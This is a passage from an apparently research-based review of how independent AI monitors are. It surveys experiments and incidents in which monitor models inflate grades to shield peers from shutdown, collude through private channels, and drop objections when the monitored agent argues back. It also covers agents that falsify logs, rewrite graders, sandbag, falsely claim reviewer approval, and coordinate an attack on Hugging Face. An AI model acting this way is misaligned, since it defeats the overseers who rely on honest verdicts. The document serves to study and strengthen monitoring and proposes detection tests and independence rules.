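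The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, keeping the relationship history the same. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI, with no statistically significant difference. With 50 runs on each side, the difference between two rates near 10% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate preference.

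This is evidence against the idea that AI models protect each other out of solidarity, which should have made them protect the machine more than the person. A general reluctance to bring serious harm on a colleague fits the results better. The models don't seem to be taking sides against people, but a monitor from a different family may be just as reluctant to condemn an agent as one from the same family.

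Some models do treat their own family better in other situations. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a budget and an office shopping list. A second agent had run short of money, and Opus could help only by giving up an item on its own list. Opus gave the money in 55.0% of sessions when the other agent was labelled Claude Opus 4.8, and in 20.6% when it was labelled GPT-5.5. Which model was actually behind the label made no significant difference (36.9% against 38.8%).

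Giving away office money is very different from approving sabotage. Cassel and colleagues also ran a monitoring task in which Claude could intervene when one agent abused another. Claude first seemed more willing to protect a model from its own family, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. They point out that nobody has established a link between this kind of regard for related models and collusion. Still, the shopping experiment is another reason to hide the agent's name from the monitor.

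### A good shared history

The higher rates for trusted peers are the closest experimental evidence on familiarity, the threat that auditor rotation is meant to reduce. Many studies of human rotation are weakened because companies decide how long to keep an auditor, but here the researchers assigned the relationship and kept the work under evaluation the same.

The evaluator's task was to mark answers against a benchmark, so a peer's trust score of 9.5 was no reason to accept a wrong answer, even if an evaluator might reasonably treat the score as a sign of competence. The bigger limitation is that the experiment varied how good the relationship was but not how long it had lasted. A long but unfriendly relationship might make a monitor no more lenient than a short one.

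The result shows that a written summary is enough to make a monitor favour an agent it has no real history with. Keeping trust scores out of the monitor's notes probably won't remove all of this favouritism, because models also protected peers with a score of only 2.1.

Replacing one of two colluding models may not be enough either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion persists after researchers remove the incentive and replace the partner. The agents in its experiments judge each other's work and can talk beforehand, so each can promise to accept the other's work. If an agent remembers such a deal, it may offer the same one to its next partner. Replacing the partner would then work only if the developer also cleared the remaining agent's memory.

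### Letting the monitored system answer

Two agents need contact to agree to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in swarms of Claude agents. Cassel and colleagues say it began "almost immediately" once the agents had a private channel. The simplest precautions are to give the monitor no channel to the agent and never to let two models review each other.

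Contact between a monitor and the system it judges can also do harm when the two have made no deal. The blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which one model made a decision, such as certifying an AI model for release, and wrote a justification. A second model, acting as auditor, gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the first model then replied to the auditor, and the auditor gave a final verdict. The 150 cases covered purchasing, exceptions to access rules and disclosures about AI models. In each one, the evidence fell slightly short of what the policy required.

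In one case, a model had passed its overall test but performed poorly for a group of small businesses. The auditor at first noticed that nobody had shown this weakness to be acceptable. The other model conceded the point but argued that the company could disclose the problem and do more tests later. In about one in eight such cases, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant without receiving any new evidence.

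Across the experiment, when the other model replied without new evidence, the auditor dropped a correct objection and gave a false approval 12% of the time. The rate fell to 4% when the auditor's instructions reminded it to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence. In the 25 cases where the other model could not reply, the auditor gave no false approvals.

These samples are small. Even if the true rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would produce no false approvals about 4% of the time. The 4% rate with the reminder could be a single case out of 25. Still, the direction of the results is plausible, and it supports Anthropic's practice of removing the agent's own explanations before its monitor reads a session.

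The experiment could not measure the benefit of a reply, because approval was the wrong answer in every case. In real monitoring, some flags are mistaken, and the agent may be able to explain why, for example by pointing to a message in which the user approved deleting a folder. To allow for this, *Who Audits the Auditors?* suggests that an auditor that has objected to missing evidence may change its verdict only if the reply supplies that evidence or the auditor explains why it was not needed. The post acknowledges that this rule is strict and that people often disagree about what counts as new evidence. A developer could instead send replies to a person or a second monitor, leaving the first verdict on record.

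Most of the remaining failures occurred when the other model could read the auditor's full reasoning and aim its reply at the exact point of doubt. If a developer allows replies, the monitor should show the agent which action it flagged but not how close the decision was.

### Signs of collusion in a model's activations

A monitor's written verdict may show no sign that it is colluding with the system it judges, so researchers have looked for collusion in models' internal activations. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions in which they had told some agents to collude. They then used the probes on other tasks without retraining. In one, an agent counts cards at blackjack and signals to a teammate using a prearranged code in ordinary table talk.

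The best probing method for each of four open-weight models separated colluding games from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Models that read only the conversation did much worse. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. The probe results somewhat overstate the performance a developer could expect, because no single method was best across all tasks and the developer would have to choose one in advance.

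The probes also transferred only partly to cases where nobody had told the agents to collude. In one set of such experiments, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a better detector would be particularly useful there.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) offer an explanation. In the original training data, every colluding agent had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. To test this, they added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The table shows how well different probes separated agents that colluded from agents that didn't.

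| Agents compared | Probe | Instruction to collude | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | Published method | Present | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers | Trained with refusers as honest examples | Present | 1.00 |
| Colluders and refusers | Trained with refusers as honest examples | Removed before the probe reads the text | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to join or refuse | Trained on those choices | Removed before the probe reads the text | 0.73 |
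| Agents with a collusive goal from training and honest agents | Trained on instructed agents | Never given | 0.995 |

The published method did no better than chance once both groups had the instruction. The 0.73 result shows that activations contain some information about the decision itself, but not enough for a reliable alarm. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest episodes, this probe caught 45% of collusion attempts. If one episode in 1,000 involved collusion, the probe would raise about 22 false alarms for every correct one.

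The 0.995 result is more encouraging because a hidden aim in an untrusted monitor would also come from training. However, Mohsin and Rahman warn that the probes may have detected other traces of the training that created the goal. An aim that a model acquired by accident, over much longer training, might leave different traces. Mohsin and Rahman also mention an experiment by Das and colleagues (2026) in which a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer colluders after the researchers told the colluders about the probe.

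A developer can use probes on its own models and on open-weight ones, but not on a competitor's closed model, because it can't read that model's activations. Using such a model as the monitor may therefore reduce the risk of collusion but make any remaining collusion harder to detect.

### Collusion by trusted and untrusted monitors

The main worry with a trusted monitor is that it will miss or misread evidence. The auditor that changed its verdict after a reply is an example, since nothing in the account suggests it knew the approval was wrong. A developer can reduce such errors with a more capable monitor, a better record of what happened, or a ban on replies.

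A small model may still show favouritism. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, researchers tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Smaller versions generally protected their peers more, though the trend was uneven. Even a model too weak to carry out a complicated deception can raise a grade from C to B. The small models may have acted more from confusion than loyalty, but either would make a monitor unreliable. A developer can check for this by asking a trusted monitor to judge failing work with and without showing it a shutdown threshold.

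The main worry with an untrusted monitor is that it will deliberately give a false verdict. Control protocols are procedures for using AI models safely even if the models may be working against their developers. Researchers treat collusion between the monitor and the system it monitors as a central way for these protocols to fail. The experiments differ in how the monitor came to protect the system and in whether they show intent.

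| Finding | How the behaviour arose | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated grades for a peer facing shutdown | Nobody asked for it, but the scenario included a partner and a shutdown threshold | Yes, in scratchpads and in different behaviour when watched |
| False labels that protect a model's refusals from training | Nobody asked for it, but the researchers stated what the label would cause | Yes, in summaries of the judges' reasoning |
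| Approval after a reply without new evidence | The monitored system argued its case | No, only leniency |
| Higher ratings for a model's own earlier turn | The action was in the same conversation | No, only leniency |
| Slightly fewer unsafe verdicts after a notice about retraining, shutdown or deployment | The researchers added the notice | No, only leniency |
| Collusion in the committee and blackjack tasks | The researchers told most of the agents to collude, and trained some to do so | Built into the experiment |

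Experiments in which researchers instruct or train models to collude are useful for testing detectors, but they can't show how often a monitor would collude on its own. The grading and labelling experiments come closer, showing that ordinary models, with no known hidden aims, sometimes knowingly give a false verdict when they can see that a true one would harm something they favour. A developer therefore has reason to worry about deliberate false verdicts even if it is confident its model isn't scheming.

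There is some other evidence of collusion that nobody requested. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues that observed it among agents reviewing each other's work. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through a channel they were not supposed to have. The evaluation group METR found that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". But these agents helped carry out an attack, which is different from a monitor approving one.

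The public evidence that a monitor will collude unprompted is therefore thin. It comes from a few artificial scenarios, and the models in the peer-preservation study are now at least a generation old. It also doesn't show how often a monitor would deliberately lie in ordinary use. A developer could try to estimate this rate by planting violations in realistic logs, but the test would have to be very large. If a monitor gave no deliberately false verdicts on 1,000 planted violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million violations.

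## Observations of AI monitors in real use

Researchers usually know which actions a monitor should flag in an experiment, but nobody knows this in real use. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face produced an unusually detailed public account of AI monitors at work. In that investigation, copies of an OpenAI model read the logs of other OpenAI agents.

OpenAI had given its agents a series of hacking exercises, many of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how heavily they had to rely on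 AI.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take a person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts, and used a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by topic. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

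In the largest batch, the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, read 1,074 transcripts from an internal OpenAI research model and 122, about one in ten, from copies of itself. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents in the incident. This made Sol an untrusted monitor. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, especially since copies of it had taken part in the attack. They also worried that reading about agents working together might make Sol more likely to think of colluding.

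Sol was never caught lying, but it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the code look harmless. The first analysis agent did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A second, which reviewed the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack, so the approval came from other agents involved in it.

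These summaries don't show why Sol was lenient. It may have been lenient because the attackers were related models, because it read their reasoning, or because it made the same mistake they did about whose permission counts. A developer could narrow down the causes by having Sol summarise similar transcripts from another company's agents. If Sol were just as lenient with them, its ties to OpenAI's models would be an unlikely explanation.

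In Claude Code, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what the monitor sees, so the agent's written reasoning can't influence the monitor. The Hugging Face investigators needed their agents' reasoning because they wanted to know, among other things, why the agents had acted as they did. But they could have asked Sol for a verdict on the commands alone before showing it the rest. In the example, the commands would probably have revealed the attack, while the excuse about the board's approval came from the agents' messages.

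### Checks on the AI analysts

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and short transcript excerpts made little sense out of context. The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to rely on the agents' conclusions. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

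The most informative checks compared the agents' work with a separate record. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators' reconstructed times matched these to within a few minutes. The investigators also picked 100 messages at random from the message board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts to find who wrote each one. It found the likely author of 99, which suggests that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents involved.

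An earlier search, on a smaller batch of transcripts, was less successful. It found who wrote 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found who wrote 6, so the first search had missed at least half of the writers in those transcripts. Fifteen messages are a very small sample, but nobody would have known about these misses without the second search.

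The investigators also had Sol search every transcript for one kind of behaviour at a time, and the results depended heavily on what it was asked to find. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own logs. A later search for tampering found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, but still missed several cases. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering was at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under a looser one.

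Sloan argues in *Digital pantograph* that a model asked to read documents answers the questions it was given, whereas people who read the documents themselves also think of new ones. Even a monitor with no ties to the agents would have this limitation.

The investigators' own independence was also imperfect. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied both the transcripts and the model that read them, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment beyond the credits. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who hopes to be reappointed faces similar pressure. Using a monitor from another model family would not have removed this pressure on the investigators.

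### A test on labelled transcripts

Nobody had read all the Hugging Face transcripts by hand, so the investigators could not calculate how much Sol had missed. For simpler tasks, METR already had *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts that people had reviewed and labelled. METR built it because it had begun using AI monitors to protect its evaluations but had no reliable way to test the monitors.

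Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used these transcripts to test five models as auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They added a second set of transcripts, in which agents took risky actions while working for real users.

The auditors searched the METR transcripts for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities, for example to avoid seeming dangerous. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

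Some of the reward hacking was easy to spot. For example, every auditor caught OpenAI's o3 when it rewrote the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and explained the change in its chain of thought. Agents that don't explain themselves may be harder to catch. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

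The sandbagging figure is less certain because most of the cases were staged. Researchers told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its recorded reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces. The UK's AI Security Institute tried prompts designed to make sandbagging models admit it, but the prompts did not reliably distinguish those models from ordinary ones. Although questioning a model differs from reading its logs, the result is a reason not to assume that auditors would catch 80% of unstaged cases.

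Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Different instructions might have worked, but the researchers stayed close to METR's original wording to keep the results comparable. Safety filters for hacking content also interfered with the Hugging Face investigators' analysis until OpenAI gave them access to Sol without those filters. Without such help from the model's maker, a developer who wants a monitor from another model family may have to use an older, less capable one.

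Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether auditors favour agents from their own company. Labelled transcripts from two companies' agents would allow a good test. Suppose a GPT auditor misses 8% of violations by OpenAI agents and 5% of violations by Claude agents. OpenAI's agents might simply be harder to catch, so the researchers also need a Claude auditor's results on the same transcripts. If it misses 6% of the OpenAI agents' violations and 7% of the Claude agents', the calculation is

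(8 − 5) − (6 − 7) = 4 percentage points.

The two auditors were lenient towards their own model families by an average of 2 points each. Differences in difficulty cancel out of this average as long as they affect both auditors equally.

### The burden of false alarms

Because most sessions are harmless, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless sessions than bad ones. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. If 2% of 100,000 sessions contain a violation, a monitor that catches 98% of violations and has a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 1,960 bad sessions and 4,900 harmless ones. If only 0.1% contain a violation, it will flag 98 bad sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones, so people will have to check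 about 52 flags for each real case. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study.

Making a monitor more independent achieves little if people ignore its reports. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes reviewers who sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false positives and left flawed environments in use. Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

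Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where someone has to catch nearly every violation, but are very useful for estimating how common violations are. If the auditor's error rates are known, the estimate is

share of bad sessions = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If an auditor flags 9% of sessions, has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 85% of violations, the estimated share of sessions with violations is (9 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 5%.

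Leniency would distort this estimate. If the same auditor catches only 65% of violations by agents from its own family, and 5% of their sessions are bad, it will flag 8% of those sessions. A researcher who assumes a detection rate of 85% will then estimate that only 3.75% are bad, a quarter below the true rate. Collecting more sessions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

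### Who monitors whom

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described using their own systems to monitor their own coding and internal agents. The table compares these arrangements with a pre-release audit and the Hugging Face investigation.

| Setting | Monitor | Monitored system | What the monitor sees | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the version Anthropic described in detail | A Claude agent | The user's messages and the agent's commands, without its explanations | The agent, then the user after repeated blocks |
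| OpenAI's internal agents | Probes, followed by AI reviewers and investigators | OpenAI agents | Internal signals in the first layer | A person at the final stage |
| Anthropic's audit before release | An AI auditing agent | A model awaiting release | The model's behaviour in test scenarios | A human auditor, who also reads selected transcripts |
| Hugging Face investigation | GPT-5.6 Sol | An internal OpenAI model and Sol | Actions and full chains of thought | Three outside investigators |

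Having a person read the transcripts makes a considerable difference. Anthropic tested its audit on three models that it had deliberately turned into saboteurs. The AI auditor identified only one by itself. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated process had scored highest for concerning behaviour. Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is a good reason for people to read the transcripts behind a monitor's report as well as its summary.

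People also need to receive the monitor's verdict directly. Zhang found coding agents that falsely claimed approval from review agents. A developer can prevent this by sending each verdict straight to the person or program that decides whether to accept the work.

A monitor's training can bias its verdicts in either direction. Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to look for hidden behaviours in other models in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. When they rewarded it for finding concerning behaviour or for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and they kept false alarms rare by including models with nothing to find.

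The trained Haiku model matched Claude Opus 4.6 in the main tests. If that carries over to real monitoring, developers could get a more capable monitor without using one of their strongest models. But the results also show that developers cannot correct leniency just by rewarding a monitor for raising more alarms.

Outside organisations also read agents' logs. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how CAISI uses AI tools to find cheating in its own evaluations. CAISI doesn't sell the models it evaluates, so it has no commercial interest in their sales, but a tool built on one of those models could still favour that model or share its errors. METR and Redwood Research have found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026)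 reports that neither group has verified the fixes.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A competitor has little reason to hide the faults it finds, though it may have a reason to exaggerate them. Daily monitoring by a competitor would require the developer to share confidential sessions, which testing a public model does not.

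### Estimating what monitors miss

A company's report that its monitor caught 50 violations doesn't show whether the monitor missed none or 500. A second monitor can help estimate how many were missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose monitor A finds 80 violations and monitor B finds 60, including 48 that A also found. B has then found 60% of A's violations. If B also found 60% of all violations, the total is 60/0.6, or 100. Together the monitors found 92 violations, so they both missed about 8.

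The method assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. If the monitors are similar, it underestimates how many violations they missed. For example, they might have 56 violations in common instead of 48. The estimated total would then fall to about 86, of which they would have found 84. Only about 2 would seem to be missing, but the monitors may share a blind spot that contains many more.

Comparing monitors in real use is also difficult because companies choose them instead of assigning them at random. If flags increase after a company switches to a monitor from a different model family, the new monitor may be stricter, but the company may also have released a riskier agent that month. If the monitors only write reports, the company can avoid this problem by running both on the same sessions.

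A monitor that blocks commands changes what the agent does next, so a company cannot compare two such monitors on identical sessions. It would have to assign each session to one of them at random. If 2% of sessions contain a violation, and one monitor catches 80% of these while the other catches 72%, the company would need about 90,000 sessions per monitor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, people would also have to review and clear about 4,400 harmless sessions for each monitor.

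## Existing independence rules and how to write one for AI monitors

A company that picks its own monitor can pick a lenient one. Rules in software engineering, banking and the evaluation of AI companies already address this problem for human checkers, and parts of those rules would also work for AI monitors.

### Rules for checking software and bank models

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), a team that did not build a system checks whether it meets its requirements and its users' needs. The main standard for verification and validation is the engineering association IEEE's standard 1012. The current edition (IEEE, 2025), published in August 2025, sets different requirements for different integrity levels, which roughly reflect how much harm a failure could do. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, from the Malaysian government agency Jabatan Digital Negara, cites an earlier edition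 for the principle that checkers need technical, managerial and financial independence, both in reality and in perception. The table shows what each kind could mean for an AI monitor.

| Independence | For human checkers | For an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | They did not build the system, and they form their own view of the problem | It has different training from the agent, or evidence that the agent cannot edit |
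| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to check and how | The team that builds the agent cannot change the monitor's instructions, cases or threshold |
| Financial | The developers do not control the checkers' budget | The team that builds the agent cannot cut the monitor's computing budget |

Financial independence matters for an AI monitor because its computing budget affects how carefully it checks. The National Academies warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent checks when they should be expanding them. A team that is late with a new agent could similarly shorten the time its monitor spends reasoning, and the company could still truthfully report that it uses the same monitor.

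Banks rely on statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to, and American regulators have long advised them to have someone other than the developer check these models. Their 2011 guidance generally called for validation by people who had no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance still advises banks to have experts challenge their models, with enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get a model changed. But it puts less weight on separating these experts from the model's developers and users, because it ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how the bank organises it.

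The guidance is also voluntary, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. It covers a traditional fraud-detection model but not a language model that monitors a bank's AI agents. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

Judging rigour instead of structure makes more sense for AI monitors than for people, because a tester can measure how many violations a monitor misses. But if no measurement is required, a bank can call almost any review rigorous. The guidance also covers something close to shared error, advising banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, since one problem could affect several at once.

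### Rules for evaluators of AI companies

AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluators of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, a company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator of its system. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts.

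The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, proposes conditions for evaluators who work inside an AI company with the same access as its senior staff. The company should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. Evaluators should also have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. Anthropic defines independence similarly in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a team from METR would have employee-like access.

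Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators are less independent than these rules suggest. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman applied METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every potential conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

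People involved in the forum's work replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He answered on December 3 with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which lists gaps in the standard. One item on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff also work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can still answer no. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer was "No". Medical and scientific journals usually also ask about recent years.

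Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose any equity the competitor held. For example, Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, though he doesn't claim that Anthropic controls it. Another objection is that evaluators may soften their findings because they hope the company they evaluate will invite them back.

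Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* closes some of these gaps. Staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce discloses funding from a company's competitors and their employees as well as from the company itself. In 2025, it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. But the policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for the company when they donated, so these figures would not include a donation made the week after the donor left.

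A time limit would easily fix the gap about recent jobs. The hope of being invited back is harder to remove because the company still decides whom to let in.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys other US proposals for independent assessment.

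All these rules apply to people and organisations, and deal with matters such as who employs a checker, who pays and who controls the report. None of them covers the choice of an AI monitor. An evaluator could meet every condition in the open letter and still have the developer's own model read the evidence, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

Bak-Coleman's point about recent employment closely applies to models too. A rule could require the monitor and the agent to come from different developers, but one developer may have trained its model on the other's outputs. Asking only who makes the monitor would miss this, just as asking only about current jobs would miss a job that ended last month.

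### Possible clauses for AI monitors

A clause requiring "sufficient independence" is hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly when a monitor has broken it. The table gives more specific clauses, the measurements that would show compliance, and ways to comply with the wording while defeating the purpose. The numbers are illustrative, and a real rule would set them according to how much harm an agent could do.

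| Safeguard | Possible clause | Measurement | Compliance on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | A monitor with different weights takes over every six months | The share of the old monitor's known misses that the new one catches | Switch to a new version that makes nearly the same mistakes |
| Different model family | Two monitors together miss at most 3% of each listed kind of violation | Joint misses on violations that people have confirmed | Test only obvious violations |
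| Fresh context | The monitor gives each verdict in a new conversation | The exact text the monitor received, and a rerun of some cases without any earlier material | Paste a summary of the old conversation into the new one |
| Blind assignment | An outsider assigns cases at random, and the monitor never sees the agent's name | A record of each draw, and the change in verdicts when testers swap names | Fill the pool with copies of one lenient monitor |
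| Hidden consequences | Nothing the monitor can read describes what a flag will do to the agent | A search of everything the monitor can open, and the change in verdicts when testers state a consequence | Remove the statement from the instructions but leave it in a shared document |
| Back-checks | People re-examine a random 1% of cleared sessions, and at least 1,000 a month | The number of completed checks, and the share of planted violations the reviewers catch | Give reviewers 20 seconds per session |

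The clause for different model families doesn't mention families. It limits the joint miss rate directly, because a monitor from another company may still make the same mistakes. Limiting the correlation between two monitors' errors would be a mistake, since a developer could lower the correlation by choosing a worse monitor. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations, with a correlation of 0.5, so that both miss 5.5%. The developer replaces one with a monitor that misses 40%, and the correlation falls to 0.2. The joint miss rate is now

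0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 6.9%.

The pair looks more independent but misses more violations.

Back-checks need a minimum number as well as a minimum rate. At a rate of 1%, a developer with 5,000 cleared sessions a month would re-examine only 50 of them. If those 50 contained no violations, up to about 6% of all the cleared sessions could still contain them. With 1,000 checks and no violations, that upper limit would be about 0.3%.

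A rule could combine clauses about procedure, which are simple to check but easy to get around, with clauses about results, such as the joint miss rate, which are harder to get around but depend entirely on the test cases. For fresh context, it could require a new conversation for every verdict and limit how often verdicts change when an outsider reruns them with only the agent's commands and the user's messages. Since verdicts vary somewhat at random, the outsider should also rerun some cases with identical text and subtract the rate at which those verdicts change.

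### How many planted violations a test needs

Suppose a clause limits a monitor's miss rate to 10%, and a tester wants to reject any monitor whose true miss rate is 20%. The tester plants violations in ordinary logs and rejects the monitor if it misses too many. The table shows how often this test gives the wrong result by chance.

| Planted violations | Monitor fails if it misses | Chance that a monitor with a 10% miss rate fails | Chance that a monitor with a 20% miss rate passes |
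|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 13% | 41% |
| 50 | 8 or more | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 15 or more | 7% | 8% |
| 200 | 29 or more | 3% | 2% |

Twenty planted violations are far too few, because the better monitor misses two on average and the worse one misses four, and either could easily miss three. To bring both kinds of wrong result down to about 5%, the approximate number of planted violations is

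n = (1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8))² / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 133.

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. Each square root measures how much the result for a single violation varies. The denominator is the squared gap between the two rates, so smaller gaps require many more planted violations. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 15% one takes about 470.

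These numbers apply to each kind of violation separately. A rule that covers eight kinds, from deleted files to stolen passwords, would need more than 1,000 planted violations. Good monitors would also fail too often. If a monitor with a 10% miss rate has a 5% chance of failing each of eight tests, it has about a 34% chance of failing at least one. The rule could allow a second test on new violations for any kind the monitor fails, as long as the tester combines both sets of results.

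Comparing two monitors takes more cases than comparing one with a fixed limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 10% and 20%, a tester needs about 200 violations per monitor. If both monitors judge the same violations and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 110 are enough. The tester needs fewer because violations that are hard for both monitors no longer distort the comparison.

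### Separating favouritism from strictness

A strict monitor can still be more lenient towards agents from its own model family. Suppose monitors A and B come from two different families, and each judges violations by agents from both.

| | Violations by family A's agent | Violations by family B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A misses | 12% | 8% |
| Monitor B misses | 18% | 22% |

A tester who uses only family A's agent will conclude that monitor A is the better choice, since it misses fewer violations. This is true, but it hides the fact that monitor A misses more violations by its own family than by the other. The double subtraction that would reveal favouritism in Hall and Thompson's auditors works here too, because it also cancels out differences in general strictness:

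(12 − 8) − (18 − 22) = 8 percentage points.

On average, each monitor misses 4 points more when the violation comes from its own family.

Subtraction can mislead when one monitor is much weaker than the other. Suppose neither monitor is biased, but both are 1.5 times as likely to miss a violation by family A's agent as one by family B's. Monitor A might miss 12% of violations by A's agent and 8% of those by B's, while monitor B misses 24% and 16%. The same calculation gives (12 − 8) − (24 − 16) = −4 points, which looks like a bias against each monitor's own family. Dividing gives 1.5 for both monitors (12/8 and 24/16), which correctly shows no bias. A tester should calculate both and be cautious if they disagree.

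The result also includes shared error, because a monitor may miss its own family's violations by misunderstanding the same things. False alarms on harmless sessions can help separate shared error from leniency. A monitor that is lenient toward its own family will probably also raise fewer false alarms about that family's harmless work, but there is no reason to expect this from a monitor that has a blind spot for certain violations.

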